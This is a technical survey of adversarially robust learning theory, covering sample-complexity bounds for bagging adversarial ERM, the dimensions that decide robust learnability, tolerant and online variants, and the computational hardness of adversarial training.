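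Let q be the number of positions i at which the vote based on the n − 1 examples other than the i-th fails on (x_i, c_i). Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that q is at most 60d, however large n is.

1. For each failure i, fix a point y_i in N(x_i) that the vote without i mislabels. Half of all sets A omit i, and at least half of those give an h_A that mislabels y_i. So at least a quarter of all sets A err at y_i.
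2. On average over A, h_A therefore errs at no fewer than q/4 of the q points. If fewer than 1/16 of the sets erred at q/5 or more points, the average would be below (1/16)·q + (15/16)·(q/5) = q/4. So at least 1/16 of all sets A err at q/5 or more points.
3. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, members of H produce at most (eq/d)^d different patterns of errors on the q points, if q ≥ d ≥ 1. Some single pattern with at least q/5 errors therefore comes from at least a fraction 1/(16·(eq/d)^d) of all sets A.
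4. If h_A errs at y_i, then A omits i, because adversarial ERM handles every example it trains on. All the sets behind that single pattern must therefore omit the same q/5 or more positions. At most a fraction 2^(−q/5) of all sets do so.
5. Comparing the two fractions gives 2^(q/5) ≤ 16·(eq/d)^d. At q = 60d, the left side is 4096^d and the right side is about 16·163^d, which is smaller for every d ≥ 1. The left side also grows faster from there on, so q must be below 60d.

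(If d = 0, H has only one member and there are no failures.)

Suppose a class of VC dimension 1 had 60 failures. By the Sauer-Shelah lemma, there would be at most 61 error patterns, so at least 1 in 976 sets would produce the same pattern with at least 12 errors. But only 1 in 4,096 sets omits 12 given positions, so there cannot be 60 failures.

The argument works because a voter errs near x_i only if it trained without x_i. A voter with many errors therefore reveals much about the random set A. But H can produce only a limited number of error patterns on these points, so the errors can convey only a little information. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that one can write the whole proof using mutual information in place of counting.

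The bound holds for any neighbourhoods N(x), even infinite ones, because the proof uses only one point y_i from each neighbourhood and fixes it before drawing A.

### From the count to new data

When the examples are independent draws from P, the left-out example can be treated as a fresh draw, so the expected adversarial risk of the vote trained on the other n − 1 examples is at most 60d/n. On the class of VC dimension 1 for which every proper learner fails at every sample size, the vote's expected adversarial risk with 1,200 examples is at most 0.05.

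The PAC definition requires a high probability of success as well as a low average risk. Markov's inequality would turn a bound on the average risk into such a guarantee, but it would multiply the bound by 1/δ, which is 100 for δ = 0.01. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead use a 2023 technique by Aden-Ali and colleagues. Their learner trains a binomial-bagging vote f_t on the first t examples for each t from n/4 to n − 1, then returns the majority vote of all the f_t.

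Example t + 1 is a fresh test for f_t, so over many values of t the number of failed tests is close to the sum of the true risks. The number of failed tests is also small. Given the first t + 1 examples without their order, each is equally likely to have come last, so f_t fails its test with probability at most 60d/(t + 1). Summing over t, the expected number of failed tests is at most 60d·ln 4, or about 83d. Concentration inequalities for sequences of dependent trials show that both statements hold with high probability, with an added term of order log(1/δ). The average risk of the f_t is therefore at most of order (d + log(1/δ))/n.

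If the final vote fails on an example, at least half of the f_t mislabel the same y, so they fail on that example too. The risk of the final vote is therefore at most twice the average risk of the f_t. These steps give a constant above 200 in front of d/n, so the theorem gives an optimal rate but not practical sample sizes.

Montasser's proof for bootstrap samples uses the same averaging over t but gets the leave-one-out bound differently. It starts from two quantities that differ only in the order of their operations:

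- E over (x, c) and S of [ max over y in N(x) of 1(h_S(y) ≠ c) ],
- E over (x, c) of [ max over y in N(x) of Pr over S of (h_S(y) ≠ c) ],

where h_S is the result of adversarial ERM on a random sample S. The first is the average risk of a single run, which need not shrink as the sample grows. The second is the largest share of runs that err at one common y, averaged over test examples, and it always shrinks.

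If the adversary must replace each input x with a point φ(x) chosen in advance, the problem is ordinary learning with VC dimension at most d, so known bounds apply. φ may depend on P and on the ERM rule, so φ(x) can be a point where the share of runs that err is largest, or nearly largest. A bound that holds for every fixed φ is therefore also a bound on the second quantity. To avoid a logarithmic factor, Montasser uses a recent bound on the square of the share of wrong votes. A bootstrap draw misses any given example with probability at least about 1/e, which yields a leave-one-out bound of order d.

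### When every member of H makes errors

In the agnostic setting, adversarial ERM may fail even on examples it trains on, so step 4 of the count no longer holds. Hanneke and Shaeiri replace that step with a comparison between kept and omitted examples.

Let r be the smallest number of training examples on which a member of H fails. For each i, let y_i be a point in N(x_i) that the largest share of runs without example i mislabel, and let p_i be that share. Draw a random set A.

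- Among the kept examples, h_A fails on no more than the best classifier for the whole sample does. On average, that classifier fails on r/2 of the kept examples, so h_A errs at y_i for at most r/2 of them on average.
- Among the omitted examples, h_A errs at y_i for half the sum of the p_i on average.
- The difference between the two counts is a sum of h_A's errors with random signs, plus for omitted and minus for kept. Its average is at most what H could achieve by fitting random signs, which is of order √(dn) for VC dimension d.

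The sum of the p_i is therefore at most r + C·√(dn), for some constant C. Dividing by n gives an average p_i of at most r/n + C·√(d/n), and r/n is the lowest adversarial risk of any member of H on the sample.

A majority vote would not preserve this bound. An example with p_i = 1/2 adds only half an error to the sum, but the vote can make a full error on it, so its risk could be twice the lowest risk in H. The learner therefore keeps the score g(x), the share of votes for +1 at x, and outputs +1 when g(x) is at least a threshold u that it learns from data.

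Suppose an example has label −1 and the highest score in its neighbourhood is 0.3. The classifier with threshold u fails on it exactly when u ≤ 0.3. If u is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, the probability of failure is 0.3, which is also the largest share of wrong votes in the neighbourhood. For label +1, failure depends on the lowest score instead, and its probability again equals the largest share of wrong votes. The adversarial risk averaged over thresholds therefore equals the largest share of wrong votes averaged over examples, and at least one threshold has an adversarial risk no higher than this average.

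The complete learner uses roughly the first two-thirds of the sample to compute scores, which it averages over values of t between n/3 and 2n/3. It then picks the threshold with the lowest adversarial risk on the last third. This choice needs little data because each held-out example affects it only through one number, the highest or lowest score in the example's neighbourhood. The learner is therefore choosing a threshold on a line, a class of VC dimension 1.

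With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess adversarial risk is at most

C·( √( L_H·(d + log(1/δ))/n ) + (d + log(1/δ))/n ),

where L_H is the infimum of the adversarial risk over H. This covers both settings. If L_H = 0, only the second term remains, and it gives the realizable rate. Since L_H is at most 1, the sample size never exceeds order (d + log(1/δ))/ε². When L_H is small, far fewer examples are enough. If L_H = 0.01 and ε = 0.01, the factor that multiplies d is of order 100, not 10,000.

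To obtain the dependence on L_H, Hanneke and Shaeiri also subtract a small amount α from every p_i and count negative results as zero. The term √(dn), which grows with the sample size, then becomes d/α, which does not. They choose α at the end of the proof, and the learner never uses it. The step that selects the threshold relies on a lemma from Engelund Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy's preprint on ordinary agnostic learning, also from 2026.

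Montasser's agnostic learner instead boosts the bagging learner on a largest subset of the sample that some member of H classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation, much as the 2019 learner did. The d term in its bound has an extra factor of log² n.

### How many runs of adversarial ERM

Exact binomial bagging uses every subset of the examples, so 300 examples would require more than 10^90 runs. In practice one would draw subsets at random, and the number of draws needed again depends on the dual VC dimension.

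The adversary may present any input, so the drawn voters must approximate the full vote at every input simultaneously. This is uniform convergence with the roles swapped, where the voters form the sample and each input is a function on voters. For any fixed accuracy, on the order of d\* + log(1/η) draws are enough to bring the share of votes within that accuracy of the full vote's share at every input, with probability at least 1 − η.

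Sampled shares can still reverse a close vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri therefore repeat the count for examples where at least a quarter of the voters err at a common point, and again find at most order d of them. All other examples have a wide enough margin that sampling does not reverse the vote. Their sampled learner needs order d\* + log(n/δ) runs for each of about 3n/4 values of t. Montasser's learner needs only d\* + log(1/δ) runs in total, because each run draws its own t. Both learners can do their runs in parallel because the runs are independent, whereas each round of boosting depends on the previous one.

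Montasser also proves that d\* − 1 runs can be too few, whatever the sample size. The simplest case has d = 1 and d\* = 3. H is a large finite class, and on each input all of its members agree except at most one. Suppose a learner has made two runs and received f₁ and f₂. The class has been built so that there are inputs u and v with these labels:

| Classifier | Label at u | Label at v |
|---|---|---|
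| f₁ | −1 | −1 |
| f₂ | +1 | +1 |
| every other member of H | +1 | −1 |

Because the sample leaves so many candidates, the classifier with adversarial risk 0 is almost certainly among the others. That classifier gives u and v different labels, but neither f₁ nor f₂ distinguishes them. The construction also randomly scrambles the inputs, so the learner cannot tell which is u. The adversary presents u when the label is +1 and v when it is −1. The learner's classifier is therefore wrong in two of the four equally likely combinations of label and order, whatever labels it gives the two inputs.

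For general d, up to 2^d − 1 members can disagree with the rest on an input. Any 2^(d+1) − 2 returned classifiers can then be split into two groups of at most 2^d − 1, with the same effect. With d = 10, a learner can still have risk above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3 after 2,046 runs, even though some member of H has risk 0.

This theorem applies to learners that get information about H only by running adversarial ERM. It uses a different family of classes for each sample size, so it does not give a single class on which such learners fail at every n. Ordinary learning has no comparable obstacle. According to Montasser's account of earlier work, a majority vote of three ordinary ERMs achieves the optimal realizable rate.

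### The 2019 and 2026 bounds

All entries leave out constant factors, and the last column is for the realizable setting.

| Learner | Examples, realizable | Examples, agnostic | Runs of adversarial ERM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montasser and colleagues, 2019 | (d·d\*·log(d·d\*/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε | d·d\*/ε² up to logarithms, plus log(1/δ)/ε² | n^d |
| *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d·log²(d/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε² | d\* + log(1/δ) |
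| Hanneke and Shaeiri | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | 2^n if exact, n·(d\* + log(n/δ)) if sampled |
| Best possible without an adversary | (d + log(1/δ))/ε | (d + log(1/δ))/ε² | none |

These rates hold for every R, though a particular class and relation may need fewer examples. They also improve some results for easier problems, such as tolerant learning with balls of two radii. The best earlier bound for that problem grew with the number of dimensions and worsened as the radii approached each other. The bagging bound in the realizable setting doesn't depend on the number of dimensions or the gap between the radii, and it allows the radii to be equal.

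When the relation is the identity, the task is ordinary classification. Binomial bagging is a new learner for this task, and the counting argument above gives a short proof of the optimal realizable rate, which Hanneke first obtained in 2015.

The proofs for bagging assume exact minimisers, but adversarial training only approximates adversarial ERM. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether a vote among adversarially trained neural networks would reduce their overfitting.

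### Classes that allow a proper learner

For some classes, the learner can replace the vote with a single member of H. The projection number of H is the smallest integer κ ≥ 2 such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from H, possibly with repeats, some member of H agrees with their majority wherever fewer than a fraction 1/κ of them dissent. If no κ works, the projection number is infinite.

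Thresholds on a line have projection number 2, because the majority vote of any collection of thresholds is itself a threshold, at their median. For halfspaces in k dimensions, the projection number is at most k + 2. Each halfspace can be treated as a point (w, b) in k + 1 dimensions. By the centrepoint theorem, some point lies in every half of that space that contains more than (k + 1)/(k + 2) of the given points. The halfspace corresponding to that point therefore gives an input the same label as the given halfspaces whenever more than that fraction of them agree.

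The three classifiers h₁₀₀, h₀₁₀ and h₀₀₁ have projection number 3. At each reserved point, only one of them disagrees with the other two, so with κ = 2 the chosen member would have to output +1 at every reserved point, and no member does. The larger classes H_n in the proof against proper learners have as many private errors as members, so their projection number equals |H_n|. The projection number of the joined class must be infinite, because no proper learner succeeds on that class.

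If κ is finite, Hanneke and Shaeiri obtain a proper learner for the realizable setting with a sample size of order

(κ·d·log κ + log(1/δ))/ε.

The learner applies the projection to all the classifiers h_A. If the projected classifier errs at some y_i in a leave-one-out test, at least a fraction 1/κ of the runs without example i also err there. The counting proof then works with 1/κ in place of 1/2 and gives at most order κ·d·log κ failures. A majority vote over different values of t would make the learner improper again, so it instead draws about log(1/δ) of the projected classifiers at random and picks the one with the lowest adversarial risk on held-out examples.

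The best earlier bound, which Bousquet and colleagues proved in 2020 for ordinary learning, had a factor of κ² instead of κ, and that factor also multiplied the log(1/δ) term. For halfspaces, the new bound gives a proper learner in the realizable setting that needs on the order of (k²·log k + log(1/δ))/ε examples, even when the neighbourhoods are not convex and the argument through AVC does not apply.

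### Why an adversary can still cost data

Hanneke and Shaeiri conclude that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed in the distribution-free sense. But Montasser and colleagues report that, for the pairs of spherical Gaussians Schmidt and co-workers studied, the adversary raises this number from a constant to at least order √k/log k in k dimensions.

A calculation with one simple learner shows where such a gap comes from. Suppose each input has 10,000 coordinates. For label +1, each coordinate has mean 1 or −1, and the learner does not know which. For label −1, every mean has the opposite sign. Each coordinate has standard deviation 5, and the adversary may change each coordinate's value by up to 0.5. The learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results and uses the average as the weights of a linear classifier.

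After a single example, each weight is the correct mean plus noise of standard deviation 5. The noise is independent across coordinates, so it largely cancels in the weighted sum. For a +1 input, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, which gives a natural risk of about 0.00004. But the adversary can lower the score by 0.5 times the sum of the absolute weights, which the noise raises to about 40,700. The average score then falls to about −10,300, and the classifier fails on almost every example under attack.

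With ten examples, the noise in each weight has a standard deviation of about 1.6. The adversary can now lower the score by only about 7,500, and the adversarial risk is about 0.004.

In general, if the noise has standard deviation σ, this learner needs about σ² examples before noise stops dominating the absolute weights. One example is enough for ordinary classification if σ² is well below √k. The gap between the two sample sizes can therefore grow to about √k, in line with the bound of Schmidt and co-workers.

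As with the bound through AVC, this does not contradict the 2026 theorems, which concern only the hardest distribution for each kind of learning. They therefore do not rule out that learning from a particular collection of photographs takes many more examples with an adversary than without one.

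## Which pairs of class and adversary are learnable

A class of finite VC dimension is learnable against every relation R, but some classes of infinite VC dimension are learnable too, such as the class of all classifiers against an unrestricted adversary. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Learning*, give a more natural case. The inputs are infinite lists of numbers, H contains the halfspaces through the origin, and the adversary can freely set every number except the first k. This rules out halfspaces that put weight on the other numbers, so the learner only has to learn a halfspace in k dimensions. The VC dimension of H does not depend on R, so it does not determine which pairs (H, R) are learnable.

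### Two candidates from 2019

In 2019, Montasser and colleagues proposed two dimensions that take account of R. The first, written w here, is the largest number of inputs x₁, …, x_w such that, for any choice of labels c₁, …, c_w, a single h in H gives the label c_i to every point of the neighbourhood N(x_i), for every i.

For example, let H contain all classifiers on the integers from 1 to 6, and let the adversary move an input by at most one without leaving that range. The VC dimension is 6. The neighbourhoods of 2 and 5 are {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and H contains a classifier for each of the four ways to give each set a single label. No three neighbourhoods are disjoint, so w is 2. For halfspaces and Euclidean balls of radius γ, w equals the fat-shattering dimension at scale γ, which is the largest number of points that halfspaces can label in every way with a boundary at least γ from each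 point.

The second candidate is the robust shattering dimension s. It allows the two labels to come from different original inputs. H robustly shatters the points z₁, …, z_s if there are inputs x_i⁻ and x_i⁺ for each i such that

- the adversary can reach z_i from both x_i⁻ and x_i⁺, and
- for every choice of labels, some h in H handles all the corresponding examples, which are (x_i⁻, −1) where the chosen label is −1 and (x_i⁺, +1) where it is +1.

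Suppose the inputs lie on the real line, the budget is 1, and H contains just two classifiers, "+1 when x ≥ 1" and "+1 when x > 1". They differ only at 1, so they cannot give opposite labels to a whole neighbourhood, and w is 0. But the adversary can move both 0 and 2 to 1, so only the first classifier is always correct on (2, +1) and only the second is always correct on (0, −1), which makes s equal to 1.

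If x_i⁻ and x_i⁺ are the same input, the second definition reduces to the first. H also labels the points z_i in every possible way, so w ≤ s ≤ d, where d is the VC dimension.

### Both dimensions bound the sample size from below

If H robustly shatters s points, a learner needs many examples even when some member of H has risk 0. Let P assign probability 1 − 8ε to the first pair and 8ε/(s − 1) to each of the other s − 1 pairs. For each pair, a coin toss fixes in advance whether P uses (x_i⁻, −1) or (x_i⁺, +1).

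A sample of (s − 1)/(32ε) examples contains, on average, (s − 1)/4 draws of the rare pairs, so for large s it almost always misses at least half of those pairs. When a test example comes from a missed pair, the adversary presents z_i. The learner has no information about that pair's coin toss, so its label for z_i is wrong with probability 1/2. Its average risk is therefore at least ½ × 8ε × ½ = 2ε. So 312 examples are too few to guarantee a risk below 0.01 with high probability when s = 101 and ε = 0.01.

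In the agnostic setting, P can use both examples of each pair and make one slightly more probable than the other. Every classifier fails on at least one of the two, because they share z_i, and the learner has to find out which is rarer. As in ordinary agnostic learning, this takes about 1/ε² observations. Montasser and colleagues obtain lower bounds of order

(s + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting, and (s + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

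Since w is at most s, the same bounds hold with w in place of s. If either dimension is infinite, the pair is not learnable.

### Touching neighbourhoods

A finite w does not guarantee learnability. To show this, Montasser and colleagues use infinitely many pairs of closed balls that touch at a single point. On the line with budget 1, we can put the pairs at 0 and 2, at 10 and 12, at 20 and 22, and so on. The two neighbourhoods in each pair share only the midpoint, which is 1, 11, 21 and so on. Every classifier in H answers −1 on the left neighbourhood of each pair, except perhaps at the midpoint, and +1 everywhere else that is not a midpoint. H contains one such classifier for every way of labelling the midpoints. (The printed formula swaps the signs for half of the classifiers, but the text beside it describes this version.)

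The points in each neighbourhood other than midpoints have fixed labels, so no neighbourhood can be labelled entirely one way by one classifier in H and entirely the other way by another. So w is 0. But H robustly shatters all the midpoints, so s is infinite and no learner succeeds.

The natural risk does not reflect this difficulty, because an unaltered input such as 0 or 2 determines its label and every member of H labels it correctly. The adversary removes this information by moving the input to the midpoint, and training examples from other pairs do not help the learner choose a label there.

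The 2019 paper left open whether a finite s is enough for learnability. In 2022, Montasser and colleagues conjectured that it is not, and that s can stay bounded while the required sample size grows without limit. Similarly, in ordinary learning with many labels, the Natarajan dimension, which has the same form as s, can be finite for a class that no learner can learn.

### A graph of datasets

The 2022 paper answers the question of learnability with a different dimension, which builds on an older idea from ordinary learning. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth's one-inclusion graph (1994) starts from the training inputs and one test input, n in total, all fixed. Each vertex is a way H can label these inputs, and an edge joins two labellings that differ at one input. If the training labels leave the test label undecided, an edge joins the two remaining labellings, and the learner predicts the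 one the edge points to. The edge directions are chosen in advance, and can always be chosen so that at most d edges leave any vertex. The learner's average probability of error is then at most d/n.

This does not work against an adversary, because the altered test input is no longer a draw from P. Different points of the same neighbourhood also lead to different graphs, and the learner may give them different labels. Montasser and colleagues therefore put all possible datasets into one global graph:

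- A vertex is a collection of n labelled examples that some member of H handles completely.
- An edge joins two collections that have n − 1 examples in common, if their remaining examples have opposite labels and neighbourhoods that share an input z. Each shared z gives a separate edge.

An orientation picks one of the two collections for every edge, and this defines a learner. Given n − 1 training examples and a test input z, the learner lists as candidates all examples (x, c) from which z could have come and which form a vertex together with the training examples. If all candidates have the same label, the learner outputs it. Otherwise, an edge joins each −1 candidate to each +1 candidate, and the learner outputs c if the orientation picks some candidate with label c on all its edges. At most one label can have such a candidate, because the orientation picks only one side of the edge between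 two candidates with opposite labels. If neither label has one, the learner outputs +1.

With the touching pairs and n = 2, suppose the training example is (10, −1) and the test input is 1. The only candidates are (0, −1) and (2, +1), so the direction of a single edge determines the answer.

The out-degree of a collection is the number of its examples with at least one edge pointing away from the collection. If all edges for an example (x, c) point towards the collection, the learner trained on the other n − 1 examples gives the label c everywhere in N(x). The number of failures in leave-one-out tests on the collection is therefore at most the out-degree. Since the examples are independent draws from P, the learner's expected adversarial risk is at most the largest out-degree divided by n.

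### Every learner gives an orientation

Conversely, we can use any learner to direct the edges. For any collection of 2n examples that some member of H handles, we train the learner on n random draws from the collection. Let p be the probability that it fails on a particular example, given that this example was not drawn. If p is below 1/2, we direct all edges for that example towards the collection.

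These instructions never conflict. When an edge joins two collections and the example that differs was not drawn, the learner sees the same training data in both cases. The label it gives the shared input z is then wrong for one of the two examples, so the two values of p add up to at least 1. Counting the examples with p of at least 1/2 shows that the largest out-degree is at most 8n times the learner's worst expected risk.

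The best orientation's out-degree can be no larger, so with 2n − 1 examples its learner has a worst-case expected risk at most four times the lowest that any learner can guarantee with n examples. This holds for every H and R in the realizable setting. The guarantee concerns only the amount of data, since the graph is usually infinite and nobody would build it in practice.

### The dimension that decides learnability

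Let D be the largest n for which the graph on collections of size n has a finite subgraph where, however the edges are directed, some vertex has an out-degree of at least n/3. Montasser and colleagues prove that H is learnable against R if and only if D is finite.

If n is larger than D, every finite part of the graph has an orientation with out-degrees below n/3. A standard selection principle combines these into an orientation of the whole graph, and the learner defined by that orientation has an expected risk of at most 1/3. Boosting reduces the risk to any ε. If D is infinite, there are arbitrarily large collections for which every orientation has an out-degree of at least n/3 somewhere, so every learner has an expected risk of at least about 1/12 on some distribution, however much data it gets.

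In the realizable setting, the sample size lies between order D/ε and order (D·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε. In the agnostic setting, the upper bound is order (D·log²(D/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε². The 2022 paper calls this bound tight up to logarithms, but the lower bound it cites is for the realizable setting, so the two bounds differ by a factor of 1/ε.

D is at least s. If H robustly shatters s points, the 2^s corresponding collections form a cube with s·2^(s−1) edges. The average out-degree is s/2 whichever way the edges point, so at least one collection has an out-degree above s/3. The four dimensions compare as follows in the examples so far.

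| Class and adversary | w | s | D | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classifiers on an infinite set, unrestricted adversary | 1 | 1 | 1 | infinite |
| Halfspaces through the origin, first k numbers protected | k | k | k to 3k | infinite |
| Touching pairs on a line | 0 | infinite | infinite | infinite |
| Any class of VC dimension d, no adversary | d | d | d to 3d | d |

In 2022 the best general upper bound on D was about d·d\*, where d\* is the dual VC dimension, and Montasser and colleagues conjectured that D is at most a constant times d. *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* confirmed this in August 2026. The leave-one-out count of Hanneke and Shaeiri gives a quick proof with an explicit constant. For each edge, we train binomial bagging on the n − 1 common examples and direct the edge towards the collection whose remaining example has the label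 the vote gives to z. An edge can point away from a collection only if the vote fails on the example left out, which happens for at most 60d examples. An out-degree of n/3 is therefore impossible once n exceeds 180d, so D is at most 180d.

A simpler formula may give the sample size needed for a fixed pair. The 2022 paper defines the full-degree dimension as the largest n for which, in some finite part of the graph, every collection has an edge for each of its n examples. This definition does not use orientations, and without an adversary the dimension equals the VC dimension. Montasser and colleagues conjecture that, for fixed ε and δ, the realizable sample size is proportional to the full-degree dimension. Hanneke and Shaeiri listed this conjecture as an open problem in September 2026. The optimal distribution-free rates do not settle it, because they concern the worst relation for a given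 class.

### Tolerance

Tolerant learning compares the learner's risk under R with the lowest risk in H under a larger relation R′. The learner must achieve

L_P(ĥ, R) ≤ inf over h in H of L_P(h, R′) + ε.

Usually R allows moves up to γ and R′ allows moves up to (1 + τ)γ, for some tolerance τ > 0.

Even a tiny tolerance can make an unlearnable pair of class and adversary learnable. In the class of touching pairs, suppose N(x) contains a midpoint. The slightly larger neighbourhood then contains points on both sides of that midpoint, where every classifier in H gives opposite labels, so every classifier in H errs on the example under R′. On all other examples, the classifiers in H agree throughout N(x). Any classifier in H therefore meets the tolerant target without data.

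For classes of finite VC dimension, tolerance was a way to avoid the large sample sizes known before 2026. The best earlier bound in k dimensions was, up to logarithmic factors, of order

(d·(log d + k·log(1 + 1/τ)) + log(1/δ))/ε.

With 10,000 pixels and τ = 0.1, the term with k multiplies d by about 24,000. The bagging paper's bound has no such term. It also applies to the tolerant setting, because the lowest risk in H under R′ is never below the lowest risk in H under R, so a learner that comes close to the lowest risk under R also meets the tolerant target.

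The tolerant guarantee can be much weaker than one that compares the learner with the lowest risk against R. Let P draw (0, −1) and (2.1, +1) with equal probability, and let γ be 1. Some threshold classifier has risk 0 against R. With τ = 0.1, the larger neighbourhoods overlap, so the lowest risk against R′ is 1/2. A constant classifier has risk 1/2 against R, so it satisfies the tolerant guarantee.

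### Relations that the learner does not fully know

Adversarial ERM uses only the neighbourhoods of training examples. Montasser and colleagues call a learner local if it has full access to H but has access to R only through these neighbourhoods. Adversarial training, their 2019 learner and both bagging learners from 2026 are local.

Local learners cannot learn every learnable pair. For each i, take an input a_i that H always labels +1, an input b_i that H always labels −1, and a point z_i that H can label either way. The adversary can reach z_i from exactly one of a_i and b_i, chosen by a coin toss. A learner that knows R needs no data, because it can give z_i the label of the input from which the adversary can reach it. Now suppose P is uniform over the 6n inputs in 3n such pairs, and a local learner gets n examples. It has no information about at least 2n of the points z_i, so it mislabels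 half of those on average. Each mislabelled point adds 1/(6n) to the risk, so the expected risk is at least 1/6.

The class in this example has infinite VC dimension. If the VC dimension is finite, local knowledge of R is enough for learning, as the bagging learners show.

The learner may not know which inputs the adversary can reach, even from the training examples. In a 2021 model by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, it can only query a perfect attack oracle. The learner submits a classifier and a training example, and the oracle returns an allowed input that the classifier mislabels, or reports that none exists. The learner can pass each returned input, with its correct label, to an online learning algorithm, which updates its classifier after every mistake. If some member of H correctly labels every allowed input for every training example, the algorithm makes no more updates than its mistake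 bound, and the final classifier also labels all these inputs correctly.

The best possible mistake bound in ordinary online learning is the Littlestone dimension of H. According to the bagging paper, its learner reduces the number of attack queries from exponential in d and d\* to polynomial, multiplied in both cases by the Littlestone dimension. The bound is useless when that dimension is infinite. This happens even for thresholds on the real line, which have VC dimension 1, because an opponent can always place the next input between the thresholds that are still possible. Similarly, the number of queries for the error-region risk is unbounded for halfspaces with real inputs, so Gourdeau limits the adversary's precision by counting a counterexample only if the classifier is wrong in a small ball around it.

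### When the clean examples are adversarial too

So far the original examples have come from the distribution P. *Robust Online Learning* (Ashkezari, 2026) drops this assumption. In each round, the adversary shows an altered input z and the learner predicts a label. The adversary then reveals an original example (x, c) with z in N(x), and the learner errs if it did not predict c. In the realizable version, some member of H must handle all the revealed examples.

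The adversarial Littlestone dimension L, which governs this game, is defined using a binary tree. Each node holds two inputs x⁻ and x⁺ whose neighbourhoods overlap. The branch for −1 adds the example (x⁻, −1), and the branch for +1 adds (x⁺, +1). H shatters the tree if, for every path from the root to the bottom, some member of H handles all the examples on the path. L is the largest depth of a shattered tree. Without an adversary, the two inputs at each node must be equal, and L is the ordinary Littlestone dimension.

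Ashkezari proves that the lowest number of mistakes a learner can guarantee is exactly L. An adversary forces L mistakes by walking down a shattered tree. At each node, it shows the learner an input that lies in both neighbourhoods, then reveals the original input whose label the learner did not predict.

For the other direction, suppose first that the learner sees both x⁻ and x⁺ and only has to choose between them. It keeps the members of H that handle everything revealed so far, and picks the choice that would leave a set of larger dimension. Every mistake then lowers the dimension by at least 1. Otherwise both choices would have left the dimension unchanged, and joining their two trees under a new root would give a deeper shattered tree than the dimension allows.

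In the real game the learner sees only z, which may have many candidate originals. It compares them in pairs, as the 2022 learner does, and outputs the label of a candidate that beats every candidate with the opposite label. If the prediction is wrong, the true original lost at least one comparison, so the error also counts as a mistake in the simpler game. The learner therefore makes at most L mistakes in total.

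L is 10 at every budget for the 1,024 thresholds "+1 from a up", where a runs from 1 to 1,024 and the inputs are all the integers. Without perturbations, an opponent forces ten mistakes by halving the set of possible thresholds in each round. With a budget of γ, it can split the thresholds in the same way by using the inputs t − γ and t + γ and showing the learner t. No opponent can force more mistakes, because a shattered tree of depth 11 would need 2,048 different classifiers.

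Without the realizability assumption, the learner's mistakes over T rounds exceed the adversarial errors of the best member of H by at most order √(L·T), up to logarithmic factors. Ashkezari also studies a learner that knows only that the relation belongs to a finite family, and obtains bounds that grow with the logarithm of the family's size. Here every round reveals one move from x to z that the adversary is allowed to make, which a clean training sample does not.

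## Computing a minimiser and replacing the 0-1 loss

The sample-size results assume that the learner can run adversarial ERM, which nests one search inside another:

min over h in H of (1/n) · Σ max over y in N(x_i) of 1(h(y) ≠ c_i).

The learner computes the inner maximum by deciding whether the adversary can make a given h fail on a given example, and the outer minimum by finding the h with the fewest failures. Either problem can be intractable when the other is easy. The outer search is difficult because the 0-1 loss is flat except where it jumps, so a small change to h usually leaves the sample risk unchanged and doesn't show which direction would lower it.

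### When the inner maximum is hard

For a halfspace, when the adversary can change each coordinate by at most γ, the inner maximum is easy to compute, because these changes can lower c(w·x + b) by at most γ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

For a classifier whose score is a polynomial of degree 2, there is probably no polynomial-time algorithm for deciding whether the adversary can make it fail on a given example. Given a graph with k vertices, suppose the inputs are lists y of k numbers and q(y) is the sum of (y_i − y_j)²/4 over all edges (i, j). If every entry of y is 1 or −1, then y splits the vertices into two groups, and q(y) is the number of edges between them. With a budget of 1 per coordinate, N(0) is the cube of all y with entries between −1 and 1. Since q is convex, it reaches its maximum at a corner of this cube. The adversary can therefore make the classifier "+1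 when q(y) ≥ t" fail on the example (0, −1) exactly when some split of the graph cuts at least t edges. Deciding whether such a split exists is the maximum-cut problem, which is NP-hard.

This concerns checking one classifier on one example. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* cites a stronger result about learning. Adversarial ERM for degree-2 classifiers is intractable under a per-coordinate budget if NP ≠ RP, the standard assumption that randomised algorithms cannot solve every NP problem in polynomial time. The problem remains intractable even when some degree-2 classifier has adversarial risk 0 and the learner only has to do better than guessing. Without an adversary, the same classifiers are easy to learn in the realizable setting, because a learner can treat each product y_i·y_j as an extra coordinate and look for a halfspace.

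Researchers have found tasks that, under cryptographic assumptions, are easy without an adversary but hard with one. Diakonikolas, Kane and Manurangsi (2020) describe those tasks as artificial in *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise*.

### Halfspaces that handle the whole sample

If some halfspace handles every training example, a per-coordinate budget turns adversarial ERM into a linear program, which standard software solves efficiently. The unknowns are the weights, the offset b and numbers u_1, …, u_k that stand in for the absolute weights. The constraints are

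c_i(w·x_i + b) − γ(u_1 + … + u_k) ≥ 1 for every example, and −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j for every coordinate.

The 1 only fixes the scale, since multiplying the weights and the offset by the same positive number does not change any label. For scans of 10,000 pixels, the program has 20,001 unknowns.

*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* extends this to a much wider range of adversaries. A halfspace that gives one label to all of N(x) gives the same label to every weighted average of points in N(x), so we can assume that N(x) is convex. The learner then needs a separation oracle, a procedure that takes x and a point z and either confirms that z is in N(x) or returns a flat boundary between z and N(x). With the offset treated as one more weight, the algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains suitable weight vectors and shrinks it:

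1. It takes the centre w of the ellipsoid as its candidate.
2. For each training example, it searches N(x_i) for a point z that w mislabels. These points form a convex set, so the separation oracle makes this search efficient too.
3. If it finds no such point, it returns w. Otherwise, every solution w′ satisfies c_i(w′·z) > 0 and w does not. The learner discards the half of the ellipsoid that violates this condition, encloses the rest in a smaller ellipsoid and starts again.

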